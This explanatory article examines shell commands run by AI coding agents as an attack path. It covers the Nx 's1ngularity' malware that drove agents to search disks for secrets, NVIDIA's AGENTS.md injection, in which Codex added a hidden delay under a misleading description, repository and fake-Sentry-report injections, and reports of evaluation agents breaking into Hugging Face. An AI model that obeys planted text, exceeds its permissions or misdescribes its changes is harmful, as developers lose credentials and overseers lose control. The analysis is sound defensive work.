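# Shell commands run by AI coding agents as an unmonitored attack path

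## How a coding agent runs a command, and what security software sees

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model works on software by reading files, editing them and running commands. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on it on the developer's machine, largely by running shell commands, which are text instructions that the operating system's command interpreter, the shell, carries out. Agents use the shell as programmers long have, to build programs, run tests, install packages and move files.

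An attacker who can insert text into a coding agent's instructions, or into the files and web pages it reads, may be able to get the agent to run commands on the developer's machine. Those commands would come from a program that the developer installed on purpose and that security software expects to open shells. Much of the published data on this problem comes from companies that sell security products or coding agents, and they have an interest in describing the gaps that their products fill.

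### From a sentence to a running program

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The language model, which usually runs on a provider's servers, only takes in and returns text, so it cannot run commands itself. A second program on the developer's machine, called the harness, runs them. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how the harness in OpenAI's Codex works.

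The harness first builds a prompt. It contains general instructions for the model, definitions of the tools the model can call, a description of the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the developer's settings, the name of the current folder, and finally the developer's sentence. One of the tools is the shell, which takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness sends the prompt to the provider, and the model returns either a message for the developer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action, such as running a particular command in a particular folder. When tests are failing, the first tool call will probably run the test suite.

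The harness now starts a shell and passes it the command. The shell starts the test program, which starts whatever programs the project's configuration names, such as an interpreter, a compiler or a small database. These programs print their results and exit. The harness adds the output, including the error messages, to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The model then returns tool calls, one after another, to search the source files, read some of them, make an edit and run the tests again. When the model returns a message without a tool call, the loop ends and the developer reads something like "the tests pass now".

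Each new prompt in Codex begins with the whole previous prompt, so a line the agent read in the second round is still in the model's input in the twentieth. When the conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Claude Code does much the same, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost in the summary, so a restriction the developer typed in the first minute can disappear.

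One reply from a coding agent can involve dozens of program starts. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recorded the system calls of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file, start a program or connect to a host. In one session, the agent's loop ran five times in ten seconds. In each round the harness opened a fresh shell, which ran a single command and exited, and between rounds the harness contacted the model's provider. The developer saw one reply, but the operating system recorded 64 program starts (about thirteen a round, or more than six a second), several encrypted connections and a tree of programs several levels deep. Hernández and Lo Prete work for Sysdig, which sells this kind of monitoring, and they don't name the agent or the task in that session,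 so the numbers give a sense of scale rather than an average.

### Borrowed authority, and three ways to misuse it

An operating system decides what a program can access by checking which account it runs under. A coding agent on a developer's machine usually runs under the developer's account. Anthropic tells users that Claude Code can run any command they could run themselves. *Introducing Prempti* (2026), the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF)'s introduction to an experimental tool for checking agents' actions, says that the agent acts inside the user's session and can reach the user's keys and passwords. The test command in the example could therefore read the developer's cloud keys, unless a sandbox (limits that the operating system enforces on files, programs and the network) blocks access to them.

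A coding agent can become what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves. The textbook deputy is an ordinary program with a flaw in its code. A coding agent can be misled without such a flaw, because its purpose is to act on plain-language instructions. Hernández and Lo Prete argue that this also makes an agent's normal behaviour harder for defenders to describe. A conventional program's code limits what it can do, so defenders can describe its normal behaviour and raise an alarm when it departs from that. An agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, which changes with every request, so in this respect it is more like a person at a keyboard than a program.

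The deputy can go wrong in three ways, and they differ in whose words reached the model.

An attacker can start the agent. Malicious software already on the machine, or somebody who has altered the agent's launch settings, can give it a prompt as though the developer had typed it. Hernández and Lo Prete add that the agents they studied have launch options that switch off their built-in safety controls. The makers intended these options for automation in trusted environments, but anyone who controls the launch can use them. An attacker in this position already has some access to the machine before the agent does anything. The agent gives them a capable program that can search the machine and that nobody is surprised to find running.

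Outsiders can also hijack an agent that the developer started for a legitimate purpose. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads as it works, such as a comment in a source file, a package description, an error message or a web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no account or software on the machine, only a place to put text that the agent will read. Bolin's account of the prompt helps to explain why this works. Codex labels the parts of a prompt by role, and the roles indicate how much weight the model should give each part. But the model receives the developer's request, the project's files and the output of commands as one long text, and a label only influences how it treats a passage. Hernández and Lo Prete regard this as a property of current language models in general, which no fix to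 a single agent will remove.

In the remaining case, an agent departs from its task without an attacker prompting it. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of cases that OpenAI began to disclose in September 2026. In one of them, an agent published data on a public website without authorisation, though it already held the data it needed. A far larger incident took place in July, when agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Elastic, which sells search and security software, has since described how the intrusion and the evaluation were connected. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Because these agents were working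 in an evaluation and not on a developer's laptop, the case is weak evidence of how fast a company would notice something similar on its employees' machines. But Hugging Face went public first, even though OpenAI was running the agents and was better placed than anyone to examine what they had done.

### What each observer records

Several things on or near the developer's machine could, in principle, notice an unwanted command. They record different parts of the same events.

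The first check is the permission prompt, which shows the developer a command and waits for approval or refusal before the agent runs it. This is the only check made by the one person who knows what the request was meant to achieve. But the prompt shows the text of the command and little of what it will trigger. A developer who approves "run the tests" also approves whatever the project's configuration starts when the tests run.

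People also stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, though this proves little by itself because most of the commands are presumably harmless. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in the same article. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with the text of a plainly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Working in a test environment instead of on their own code may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Even allowing generously for both, a safeguard that most people click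 through is weak. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making the automatic check the default on several of its plans.

The session record is the agent's own log of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. Claude Code, for example, writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the user's home folder. In the failing-tests example, the file would hold the developer's request, each command the model generated and its output. The session record is the natural place to look for the reason behind a command because it keeps the request and the command together.

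The agent's session record also has gaps. Its smallest entry is a single action, which can include many operations. Bühler and colleagues watched an agent check a list of academic references against an online catalogue. The session record showed one piece of code, while the system calls showed 35 connections to the catalogue to look up seven titles. If the code had also opened a private key, the record would have looked the same unless the code's own text or output revealed it. The record is also the agent's own account of what it did, and Bühler and colleagues accept it as evidence only to the extent that the agent is cooperative. Some model providers return the reasoning in encrypted form, so the log keeps the actions but not the agent's stated reasons for them. Finally, any program running under the developer's account can access the folders where agents keep their session data, as Hernández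 and Lo Prete point out, and that includes a program introduced by the attacker.

Companies can also log an agent's tool calls, as Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes. Cursor can call an outside program at fixed points in its loop, such as just before a shell command, and Elastic used this to record its own employees' agents from May 2026. In about two months it collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. File reads outnumbered shell commands by roughly four to one, because agents mostly look through the code before changing anything. Each entry holds the time, the user, the machine, the tool, the command and the path of any file. Elastic chose to leave out prompts, the model's replies and the contents of files, and says that this made the project easy to explain to its engineers. Without them, the log doesn't show why an agent acted, so if planted text steered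 it, only the resulting actions would appear. A developer with administrator rights can also remove the logging, and the owner of a Mac can edit the log file before it is sent from the machine, though a machine that stays active while its events stop is a warning sign.

Like the session record, logs of this type contain only tool calls as the agent declares them, a limit CNCF acknowledges for its own tool. If an agent compiles a new program and runs it, the log has one entry for compiling and one for running, but nothing on what the program did.

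Endpoint detection software, or EDR, watches the programs, files and connections on a computer and raises alerts or blocks actions. It works partly by recognising files known to be malicious, which does little against a hijacked agent because the agent carries its maker's valid signature and the shell came with the operating system. That leaves behavioural rules, which fire on what a program does, whatever the program is. One rule might fire when a program decrypts the passwords saved in a browser, and another when a program arranges to start again after a reboot.

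Security companies commonly sort such rules by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its techniques are ways of doing something, and its tactics are the goals they serve, such as credential access, execution and persistence. Elastic, in a write-up of suspicious activity on one developer's Mac, describes tactics as "the why of a technique". A tactic label gives the purpose an action would serve if an attacker were behind it, so an alert labelled "credential access" shows only that something touched credentials, not why. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* uses these tactics to sort the alerts that coding agents set off, and expressly declines to call the activity malicious.

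EDR also records process ancestry, the chain showing which program started which. For the failing tests, the chain might run from the terminal window to the agent, then to a shell, the test program and an interpreter. Elastic publishes a detection rule that searches the ancestry of each alert for an AI tool, which could not work if ancestry did not link commands to agents. Elastic therefore overstates the problem when it says, in its account of its tool-call log, that EDR cannot tell the agent's commands from the developer's because everything happens under the developer's account and inside programs the developer launched. Making the link does take work, and Hernández and Lo Prete had to map the installation paths and ancestry of each of their three agents separately because each looks different to the operating system. Gemini CLI, for example, runs inside a general-purpose interpreter that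 many other programs share. An agent inside an editor is even harder to distinguish, because the same editor may also open the terminal in which the developer types.

Process ancestry can help when an attacker started the agent, because the program that launched it appears above it in the chain, where a terminal or an editor should be. It doesn't help against indirect prompt injection, because the developer started the agent and the agent started the shell, so the chain is the same as in normal use. The injection happens while the model processes its prompt, and no system call marks it.

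Network monitoring records which hosts a machine contacts, when, and how much data passes. While the agent worked on the failing tests, it would record encrypted traffic to the model's provider, and perhaps a connection to a package registry if a test needed a new package. *What OpenTelemetry can and cannot tell you about your AI agents*, by Kovrr, which sells software for assessing cyber risk, notes that the connection to the provider looks the same whatever the agent does next. Connections that the commands themselves make are more informative, because an unfamiliar destination may stand out. But many places where a thief might send stolen data, such as code-hosting sites and cloud services, are ones that developers use all day.

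EDR and network monitoring provide a good account of what ran, but don't record what the developer asked for. That request is in the session record, which has only a coarse account of what ran. Comparing the request with what ran therefore requires someone to read both sources together.

### Three meanings of "unmonitored"

Security software does detect some of what coding agents do. Rules from both Sophos and Elastic fired on real coding agents, many of them harmless. Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) claims in its title that existing security software misses what agents do, which is wrong as a general statement. The article offers no measurements and then describes a product that would close the gap. The claim is still partly true, but "unmonitored" can mean at least three things, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

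"Unmonitored" can mean that no rule fires, even if EDR stored every event, because everything the agent does falls within what agents and developers do every day. Reading files that hold credentials is one example. In Elastic's log, agents constantly read project settings files with passwords in them, because the settings for a database connection are kept there. A rule that fired on each such read would produce too many false alarms. Elastic proposes to learn the usual number of reads for each machine and to look for jumps, such as twenty reads in an hour outside the project folder on a machine that normally shows four a day. That would catch a hijacked agent that searches through many files, but not one that reads a single file in a folder it has an ordinary reason to be in. When no rule fires, the defender needs a better rule, which is possible only if some behaviour distinguishes the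 attack from ordinary work.

It can also mean that a rule fires and an analyst dismisses the alert because a trusted agent started the program that caused it. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that its analysts had tagged for AI involvement. It confirmed 34 as real attacks, while 25 were harmless developer tools that had triggered behavioural rules. An analyst who has closed a series of harmless alerts about programs started by Claude Code will understandably be slower to suspect the next one. A team that writes a standing exception for the agent makes dismissing these alerts a policy. After its investigation of the Mac, Elastic advises against such exceptions. It says alerts about exposed credentials, hidden routes into the machine or programs that survive a restart should stay open even if Claude or Cursor is among the parent processes. It gives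 no figure for how often analysts wrongly dismiss such alerts. A new rule would not help here, because the existing one already detected the activity. The failure is in how people sort the alerts, and fixing it takes analysts' time.

In the third meaning, a record exists, perhaps a detailed one, but nobody can tell from it whether the user wanted the action. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to tidy up some code. The agent looks up documentation on the web, finds an instruction an attacker has planted there, and writes a backdoor. A monitor inside the agent's software records that a script ran successfully, and one in the operating system records that a shell wrote to a file. Both entries are accurate, but both would be the same if the agent had done the job properly. More detail of the same kind would still not show whether the user wanted the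 action.

Judging whether a command was legitimate requires knowing what the developer asked for, but requests are short and leave steps out. A developer who asks for passing tests has not asked the agent to install a new package or connect to the registry that supplies it, but will usually accept both if a test needs the package. An agent takes many such steps in every session without asking about each one. So even someone who can see the developer's request, the model's reasoning and every system call must still judge whether the agent installed the package to fix the tests or because someone else wanted it installed.

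## The Nx package attack of August 2025

In August 2025 an attacker put malware into Nx, a free tool that JavaScript developers use to build and test their projects. The malware launched coding agents on the machines it infected. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's review of the attack for the Nx maintainers, reports that developers install Nx about six million times a week from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The attack is widely known as "s1ngularity", after the name of the public repositories where the stolen data appeared.

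### From a stolen token to an infected machine

Publishing a version of Nx on npm requires a token, a secret string that works like a password. The maintainers kept theirs on GitHub, which hosts the project's source code and runs its automated workflows. According to their advisory, listed in the public vulnerability database OSV as *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), an attacker stole the token through a flaw in a workflow they had added on 21 August to check the titles of proposed changes. The flaw let outsiders run commands on the project's build system. Someone described it on X that evening and the maintainers withdrew the workflow the next day, but older branches of the code still contained it. On 24 August the attacker used the flaw, probably through one of those branches, to start the workflow that publishes Nx and make it send the npm token to an outside address. The maintainers worked this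 out from GitHub's logs only on 27 August.

By then the attacker had used the token. The first malicious versions appeared on npm at 6:32 pm US Eastern time on 26 August, and within about two hours there were eight of the main package, plus malicious versions of several companion packages. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* points out that the attacker published them directly to the registry and didn't change the source code, so a developer who read the code on GitHub first would have found nothing wrong. The malicious versions lacked the signed statement of origin that recent Nx releases carry, but npm installs packages without one.

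A user warned of the attack in a public post on the project's GitHub page at 8:30 pm. A team member noticed the post almost an hour and a half later, and npm removed the main packages at 10:44 pm, after they had been available for four hours and twelve minutes. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), an early analysis from the security company StepSecurity, gives the window as just over five hours, but its own timeline has npm removing the packages after about four. The longer figure fits the time when the project's owner cut off the compromised account. Two companion packages remained available until 6:20 the next morning, nearly twelve hours in all.

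An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as the package is installed, with the permissions of whoever installed it. The attacker used such a script, so the malware ran even if the victim never ran Nx. Some victims had not chosen to install Nx either, because the maintainers' VS Code extension fetched the latest version to check its version number. According to OSV's copy of the advisory, opening the editor during those four hours was enough to run the malware.

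The script stopped immediately on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it collected the victim's GitHub and npm login tokens and the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. It then used the GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded everything there in an easily reversible encoding. It also added a line to the shell's startup files that tried to shut the machine down whenever the developer opened a terminal. GitHub began hiding the repositories the next morning. *s1ngularity* (2025), by the cloud security vendor Wiz, estimates that they were public for about eight hours, long enough for the attacker and anyone else to copy them.

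### The search by AI tools

Before the upload, the attacker's script checked whether the machine had the AI command-line tools Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts switched off and instructed it in plain English to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets and write their locations to a list. The script could then add those files to the upload. Kurmi calls this the first known case of its kind and, elsewhere in the same article, one of the first.

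Malware that searches a disk normally contains the code for the search, which security software can detect. This script instead contained a paragraph of English, from which the model generated commands on each machine. The commands could therefore differ between victims, and the attacker could change the whole search by rewriting a sentence. The attacker did this several times during the evening, concentrating first on cryptocurrency wallets and later on configuration files. The search was also run by a coding agent that the developer had installed on purpose, so someone looking only at file access would have seen the agent reading files as usual.

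This disguise covered only part of the attack. Ordinary code stole the tokens and environment variables, and the English paragraph was readable in the package, so a scanner could search for it like any other text. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the AI step gave the attacker more flexibility and a better chance of evading detection, but made the attack less consistent because more things had to go right.

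Many of the attack's attempts to search victims' machines with AI coding agents failed. Among the more than one thousand victims in Wiz's data, about half had at least one of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. Some of these tools had no credit left or no valid login, and Claude Code sometimes asked for a person's approval before it would run without its checks. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, Amazon Q (which runs on Claude models) refused at a similar rate, and Gemini refused less often. One version of the request described the search as authorised security testing, which led to refusals. Gemini CLI's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs, even though the permission prompts were off. In many other runs, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and returned fourteen or fifteen harmless files.

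Wiz concludes that the AI step got data out in under a quarter of cases. It doesn't define a case, but the share fits the 250 uploads of extra files it found among just over a thousand victims. About half of those victims had no agent for the script to start. The rate would be closer to half if only machines with an agent were counted, though some of the uploads may have contained only Nx's own files.

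GitGuardian (2025), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, measured this step separately and got a lower figure. It found AI tools on a third of the affected systems. The script targeted these tools on 366 systems, and on 95 of those (26%) the agent wrote the requested list. GitGuardian attributes the failures largely to refusals, which it calls an unintended but valuable defence. Wiz's breakdown suggests that faulty set-ups and searches in the wrong folder mattered at least as much. Refusal also seems an unreliable defence, since agents refused only one request in four, and these rates are for the models of August 2025.

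Even where the search worked, it yielded little. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working credentials among more than 20,000 files uploaded through the AI step, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. It found no sign that the attacker had obtained any cryptocurrency. The first stage of the attack leaked over 2,000 verified credentials, so the agents contributed less than 5%.

### The traces and who could see them

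On the machine, the most distinctive trace was an installer starting a coding agent. npm would have started the script's interpreter, which would then have started Claude Code or one of the other agents. Few packages have any reason to start a coding agent during installation, so a rule based on process ancestry could have caught this with a modest number of false alarms. In this respect, using an agent made the attack easier to spot, because a script that searches the disk with its own code looks much more like the many install scripts that read files for legitimate reasons.

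Endpoint detection software usually also records the settings a program starts with, so it could have shown that the permission checks were off. That alone would be a poor reason for an alert, since many developers switch them off too. A better reason would be that an installer had started an agent with the checks off.

Some of the traces were unrelated to AI. The script ran GitHub's command-line tool to retrieve the developer's stored token, changed the shell's startup files, and connected to GitHub during installation. Kurmi ran one of the malicious versions under Harden-Runner, StepSecurity's monitor for automated builds, which flagged the connections to GitHub as abnormal and recorded the chain from the installer to the GitHub tool. The test favoured the monitor, since StepSecurity sells it and the attack was already public. Abnormal connections are also easier to spot in an automated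 build, which does much the same thing every time, than on a developer's laptop, which connects to GitHub throughout the day. Kurmi doesn't mention an agent among the programs the script started, so the test shows little about whether a monitor would have caught the AI step.

If the tool kept a record of the agent's session, that record would have contained the attacker's request word for word, which is why Kurmi advises victims to check the histories of their AI tools. Such a record helps an investigator who already suspects something, but a log in a developer's home folder doesn't trigger an alert by itself.

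The new repositories were the most visible trace of the attack. They were public and their names followed one pattern, so anyone could have found them, and GitHub had logged the creation of each in the victim's account. But many of the accounts were personal, and Wiz found that the evidence often lay outside any log the victim's employer could see. The companies whose secrets had leaked had no alert that would have prompted them to look for the repositories. The Nx maintainers opened notices in the leaked repositories to warn the owners, but the news often failed to reach the companies' security staff. When Wiz contacted more than 50 of the worst-affected organisations, the vast majority said they were hearing of the attack for the first time.

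### Counting the damage

The maintainers published the times and version numbers of the attack but no count of its victims. The counts come from Wiz and GitGuardian, which both examined the repositories that GitHub took down. In a second stage, on 28 and 29 August, someone used the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. A third stage, against a single organisation, began on 31 August.

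| Stage and source | Accounts | Repositories | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, Wiz | over 1,700 users | no exact count | over 2,000 |
| First stage, GitGuardian | no count | 1,346 created by the malware, 1,079 of them with a credential inside | 2,349, about half still valid |
| Second stage, Wiz | at least 480, two-thirds of them organisations | over 6,700 private ones made public | thousands of valid ones |
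| Second stage, GitGuardian | no count | 10,767 private ones made public, 2,399 of them with a credential inside | 82,901, of which 11,168 valid |
| Third stage, Wiz | 2 users | over 500 from one organisation | no count |

The repositories in the first stage held stolen data, while those in the second were victims' own work, so adding them together makes little sense. GitGuardian's summary lists 1,079 compromised developer systems, but the body of its article shows that it counted repositories, and some victims had several because the malware ran more than once. SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined*, citing BleepingComputer, gives totals of more than 2,000 accounts and 7,200 repositories. These look like sums of Wiz's figures for the two stages. If so, the account total may count twice anyone who lost a token in the first stage and private repositories in the second,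 and the repository total leaves out the repositories that the malware created.

The second-stage counts differ by about 4,000 repositories. Kurmi reports that the attackers also copied organisations' repositories into compromised users' accounts. These copies may account for part of the difference, but neither company explains it. Every first-stage count is a minimum, because the malware could upload only from machines where it found GitHub's command-line tool with a working login. An unknown number of other machines may have run it without leaving any public trace.

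More than a day after GitHub took down the repositories, Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked them in bulk around 30 August. When Wiz wrote its review, over 40% of the leaked npm tokens, almost 100, were still valid. According to Datadog Security Labs, attackers used tokens left over from the Nx attack to start Shai-Hulud, a self-copying program that spread through npm packages in September 2025.

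### What an agent adds to an existing compromise

The AI agents seem to have added little to the attack. The install script already ran under the developer's account, so it could read any file that the agents could, and it did not need a language model to search the disk for files whose names suggested sensitive contents. Ordinary code stole the GitHub tokens that made the second stage possible, and fewer than 100 of the thousands of stolen credentials came from the AI step.

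OpenAI had made much the same argument a week before the Nx attack, in answer to a report from the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* concerns AGENTS.md, a project's file of standing instructions for coding agents. An NVIDIA team that tests AI systems by attacking them wrote a malicious library and included it in a toy program that printed a greeting. The team then asked Codex, running in an isolated environment without internet access, to change the greeting. When Codex built the program, the library ran and wrote its own AGENTS.md file. Codex treated this file as part of the project's configuration and followed it, adding a five-minute delay to the program and proposing the change with a description that didn't mention the delay.

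The attacker reached the agent through a file that agents are designed to trust, and used the agent's permission to edit the code and propose changes. The resulting record was a visible line in the code under a misleading description.

NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added to an ordinary compromised library, and whether a reviewer wouldn't see the delay among the changed lines. NVIDIA replied that an attack that uses a model can adapt to what it finds, and that manual review has limits. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly higher than that already posed by a compromised library and public model APIs, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because its attack starts with malicious code already running, but maintains that redirecting the agent is a new kind of supply-chain risk that the industry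 should consider.

OpenAI is right that the agent gave the library no new access, since the library could have edited the source file itself. OpenAI's point about model services is weaker. Malware that calls a model directly needs an account with the provider and a network connection, and a connection from an unfamiliar program may stand out on a developer's machine. The developer's agent already has an account and a connection, and its traffic to the provider is expected.

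The agent also changes how the damage looks afterwards. In NVIDIA's test, a tool the developer trusted added the delay as part of a change the developer had requested, under a description that matched the request. The delay would have stayed in the program after someone removed the library. An investigator reading the file's history would have found the agent's edit first and then had to trace it back to the library. Still, this was one demonstration on a toy program, and the disguise was thin. The planted file also told Codex to ignore the developer's request, so the finished code that NVIDIA prints still has the old greeting. A developer who ran the program would have waited five minutes and then seen the wrong greeting.

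So the sceptic has the stronger argument about what an attacker can reach, but a weaker one about what a defender will notice. Process ancestry could have exposed the Nx script, but it would not help against NVIDIA's library, because there the developer started the agent. A defender would instead have to watch for unexpected changes to the instruction file, which NVIDIA recommends along with pinning the exact versions of a project's libraries. This does not settle the question for attacks that need no malware on the machine, where the agent is the attacker's only way to run a command.

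Malicious code can also arrive through the agent itself. AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace, reported in *Plugin4Shell* (September 2026) that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI failed to check that an installed plugin was the version a marketplace had reviewed. Whoever controlled the plugin's source could therefore replace it with malicious code. Help Net Security reported in *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by 18 September, Microsoft had not, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI without a fix.

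## Two tests in which agents took outside text for instructions

In June 2026, two groups of researchers published tests in which a coding agent ran an outsider's code on a machine with no malware on it. In the Nx attack and in NVIDIA's test, malicious code was running before the agent became involved. In the June tests, the attacker could only publish a software project or send in an error report and wait for an agent to read it.

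### A project that fetched its harmful part during setup

One test came from 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems and sells a scanner for those flaws. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe building a public repository that looked like a software deployment tool and then asking Claude Code to get it running.

Claude Code read the project's setup notes and installed the required packages. When it tried to use the program, the program stopped with an error message that named a setup command, which Claude Code ran. The command started a script in the repository, which looked up a setting in an internet record that the researchers controlled and ran the contents as a command. This opened a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's over which the attacker can type commands. The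 developer saw two lines of output, one announcing the setup and one reporting that the environment was ready.

Anyone with a GitHub account could publish such a project, and Hall and Engelbrecht suggest that an attacker could spread the link in a job posting, a tutorial or a chat message. Claude Code followed the notes because the developer had asked for a running project, and developers normally learn how to run a project from its notes and error messages. The test is a borderline case of indirect prompt injection because the agent never departed from its task, and a developer working alone might well have run the same command. But with the agent doing the setup, a cautious person was less likely to open the script before it ran.

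The command ran under the developer's account, so the attacker could read any cloud keys and GitHub tokens in the environment, and could leave a login key or scheduled job to get back in.

The repository contained a short script that fetched text from an outside server and ran it, which Hall and Engelbrecht call "the whole trick". They nevertheless claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack and no human reviewer would ever see it, because the harmful command was never in the repository. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* repeats that the repository contained no malicious code, but this is true only of the final command. A reviewer who opened the script would have had good reason to reject it, since a script that runs whatever an outside server returns is dangerous even if the server returns something harmless today. A scanner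 could look for the same pattern, though it would raise some false alarms because legitimate installers sometimes do something similar. Claude Code could also have read the script before running it.

The attacker can change the record at any time without touching the repository, so reviewing or scanning the repository could not have revealed what the record would contain on a given day. A project that was harmless when somebody tested it may be harmful a week later.

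The permission prompt was the developer's best chance to stop the attack. Hall and Engelbrecht write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command, and they describe the setup step as authorised in advance, but they don't give Claude Code's permission settings, its version or the number of attempts. Even if a prompt had appeared, it would have shown an ordinary setup command. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show developers what such a command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script fetches. Showing the script is easy, but showing what it fetches is harder to do reliably because the fetched content can change between the check and the run.

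It is also debatable whose mistake this was. In July 2026, Wiz reported a different attack that also used a malicious repository. According to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026), Anthropic replied that the developer had chosen to trust the folder and had approved the edit, although the prompt named a harmless file while the edit changed a sensitive one.

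Endpoint software had a better chance of detecting the attack than Hall and Engelbrecht allow. They say network monitoring shows only a name lookup, which every computer makes all day, but they describe what each observer sees only up to that lookup, before the reverse shell opens. After that, a shell on the developer's machine was taking its input from an unfamiliar outside host. Endpoint products commonly have behavioural rules for this, which don't depend on recognising the text of the command. Hall and Engelbrecht don't mention any endpoint software on the test machine, so their test doesn't show whether a rule would have fired, or how soon.

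### A false error report

Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, ran the other test. The company launched publicly in June 2026 to protect organisations from rogue agents, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. Its *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), published that month, named the attack "agentjacking".

The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. A website's code runs in its visitors' browsers, so it has to contain a key that lets any browser send Sentry a report. The key is public by design and only allows sending reports, not reading them. Anyone who finds it can therefore send a fake report. Tenet's fake reports included a section of advice, formatted like Sentry's own, that recommended running a command.

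Coding agents can read Sentry's reports through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside services. When a developer asked the agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the false report along with the real ones, treated the advice as part of the diagnosis and ran the command under the developer's account. The command downloaded and ran a package that Tenet had placed on npm.

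The agent had good reasons to treat the text as guidance. The developer had connected Sentry on purpose and sent the agent to find advice on fixing errors, and the text arrived through that connection as such advice. But the connection showed only that Sentry had received the report, not that anything in it was true. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, agents ran the command even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

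Anthropic's argument about trusted folders is weaker here. A developer who downloads an unknown project has at least chosen that project, but one who connects Sentry may never have considered that strangers can write to it.

The attack changed nothing in the company's own code, so a code reviewer or repository scanner would have had nothing to examine. An npm package scanner would have had more to examine, because a real attacker's package would have to contain the harmful code or something that fetches it. The developer could have caught the attack at the permission prompt, which would have shown a command to run an unfamiliar package. *Every Step Was Authorized* (2026), by Propelex, a company that sells AI security services, attributes the failed attempts to agents that paused to ask for confirmation, and advises making the pause compulsory. A compulsory pause would help somewhat, but most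 testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command, and a command that seems to come from Sentry looks less dangerous.

Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports Tenet's account that Sentry accepted the problem was real but would not attempt a fundamental fix, because it considered the attack "technically not defensible". Instead, Sentry began filtering out one string of text from Tenet's demonstration, which stops a repeat of the demonstration but not an attacker who words the report differently. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* says Sentry suggested putting a defence in software on the model's side. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that Sentry describes its connector as designed for coding agents with a person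 in the loop.

Sentry is right that it can't reliably tell an invented crash from a real one when the key has to be public. But it also supplies the connector that passes reports to agents, and it could use that connector to mark which words came from the sender and which from Sentry. The labels would keep an attacker's text from passing as Sentry's, but they wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the agents in Tenet's tests also ignored instructions to distrust outside data.

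Tenet's follow-up, presented in August at the DEF CON security conference, suggests that marking the text would also be hard to keep up. In one version, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026), Sentry's own AI assistant, Seer, read a false report and repeated the false fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then trusted the advice, which by that point did come from Sentry. In another version, a firewall from the web company Cloudflare blocked a hostile request and logged it word for word, so an agent that later reviewed the log read the attacker's text. That version worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, which was running the model Sonnet 4.6 according to SC Media. The agent used its access to the targeted company's Cloudflare settings to redirect that company's web traffic.

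### What Tenet counted

The press widely reported three different measures from the June test: 2,388 exposed organisations, more than 100 real targets and a success rate of 85%.

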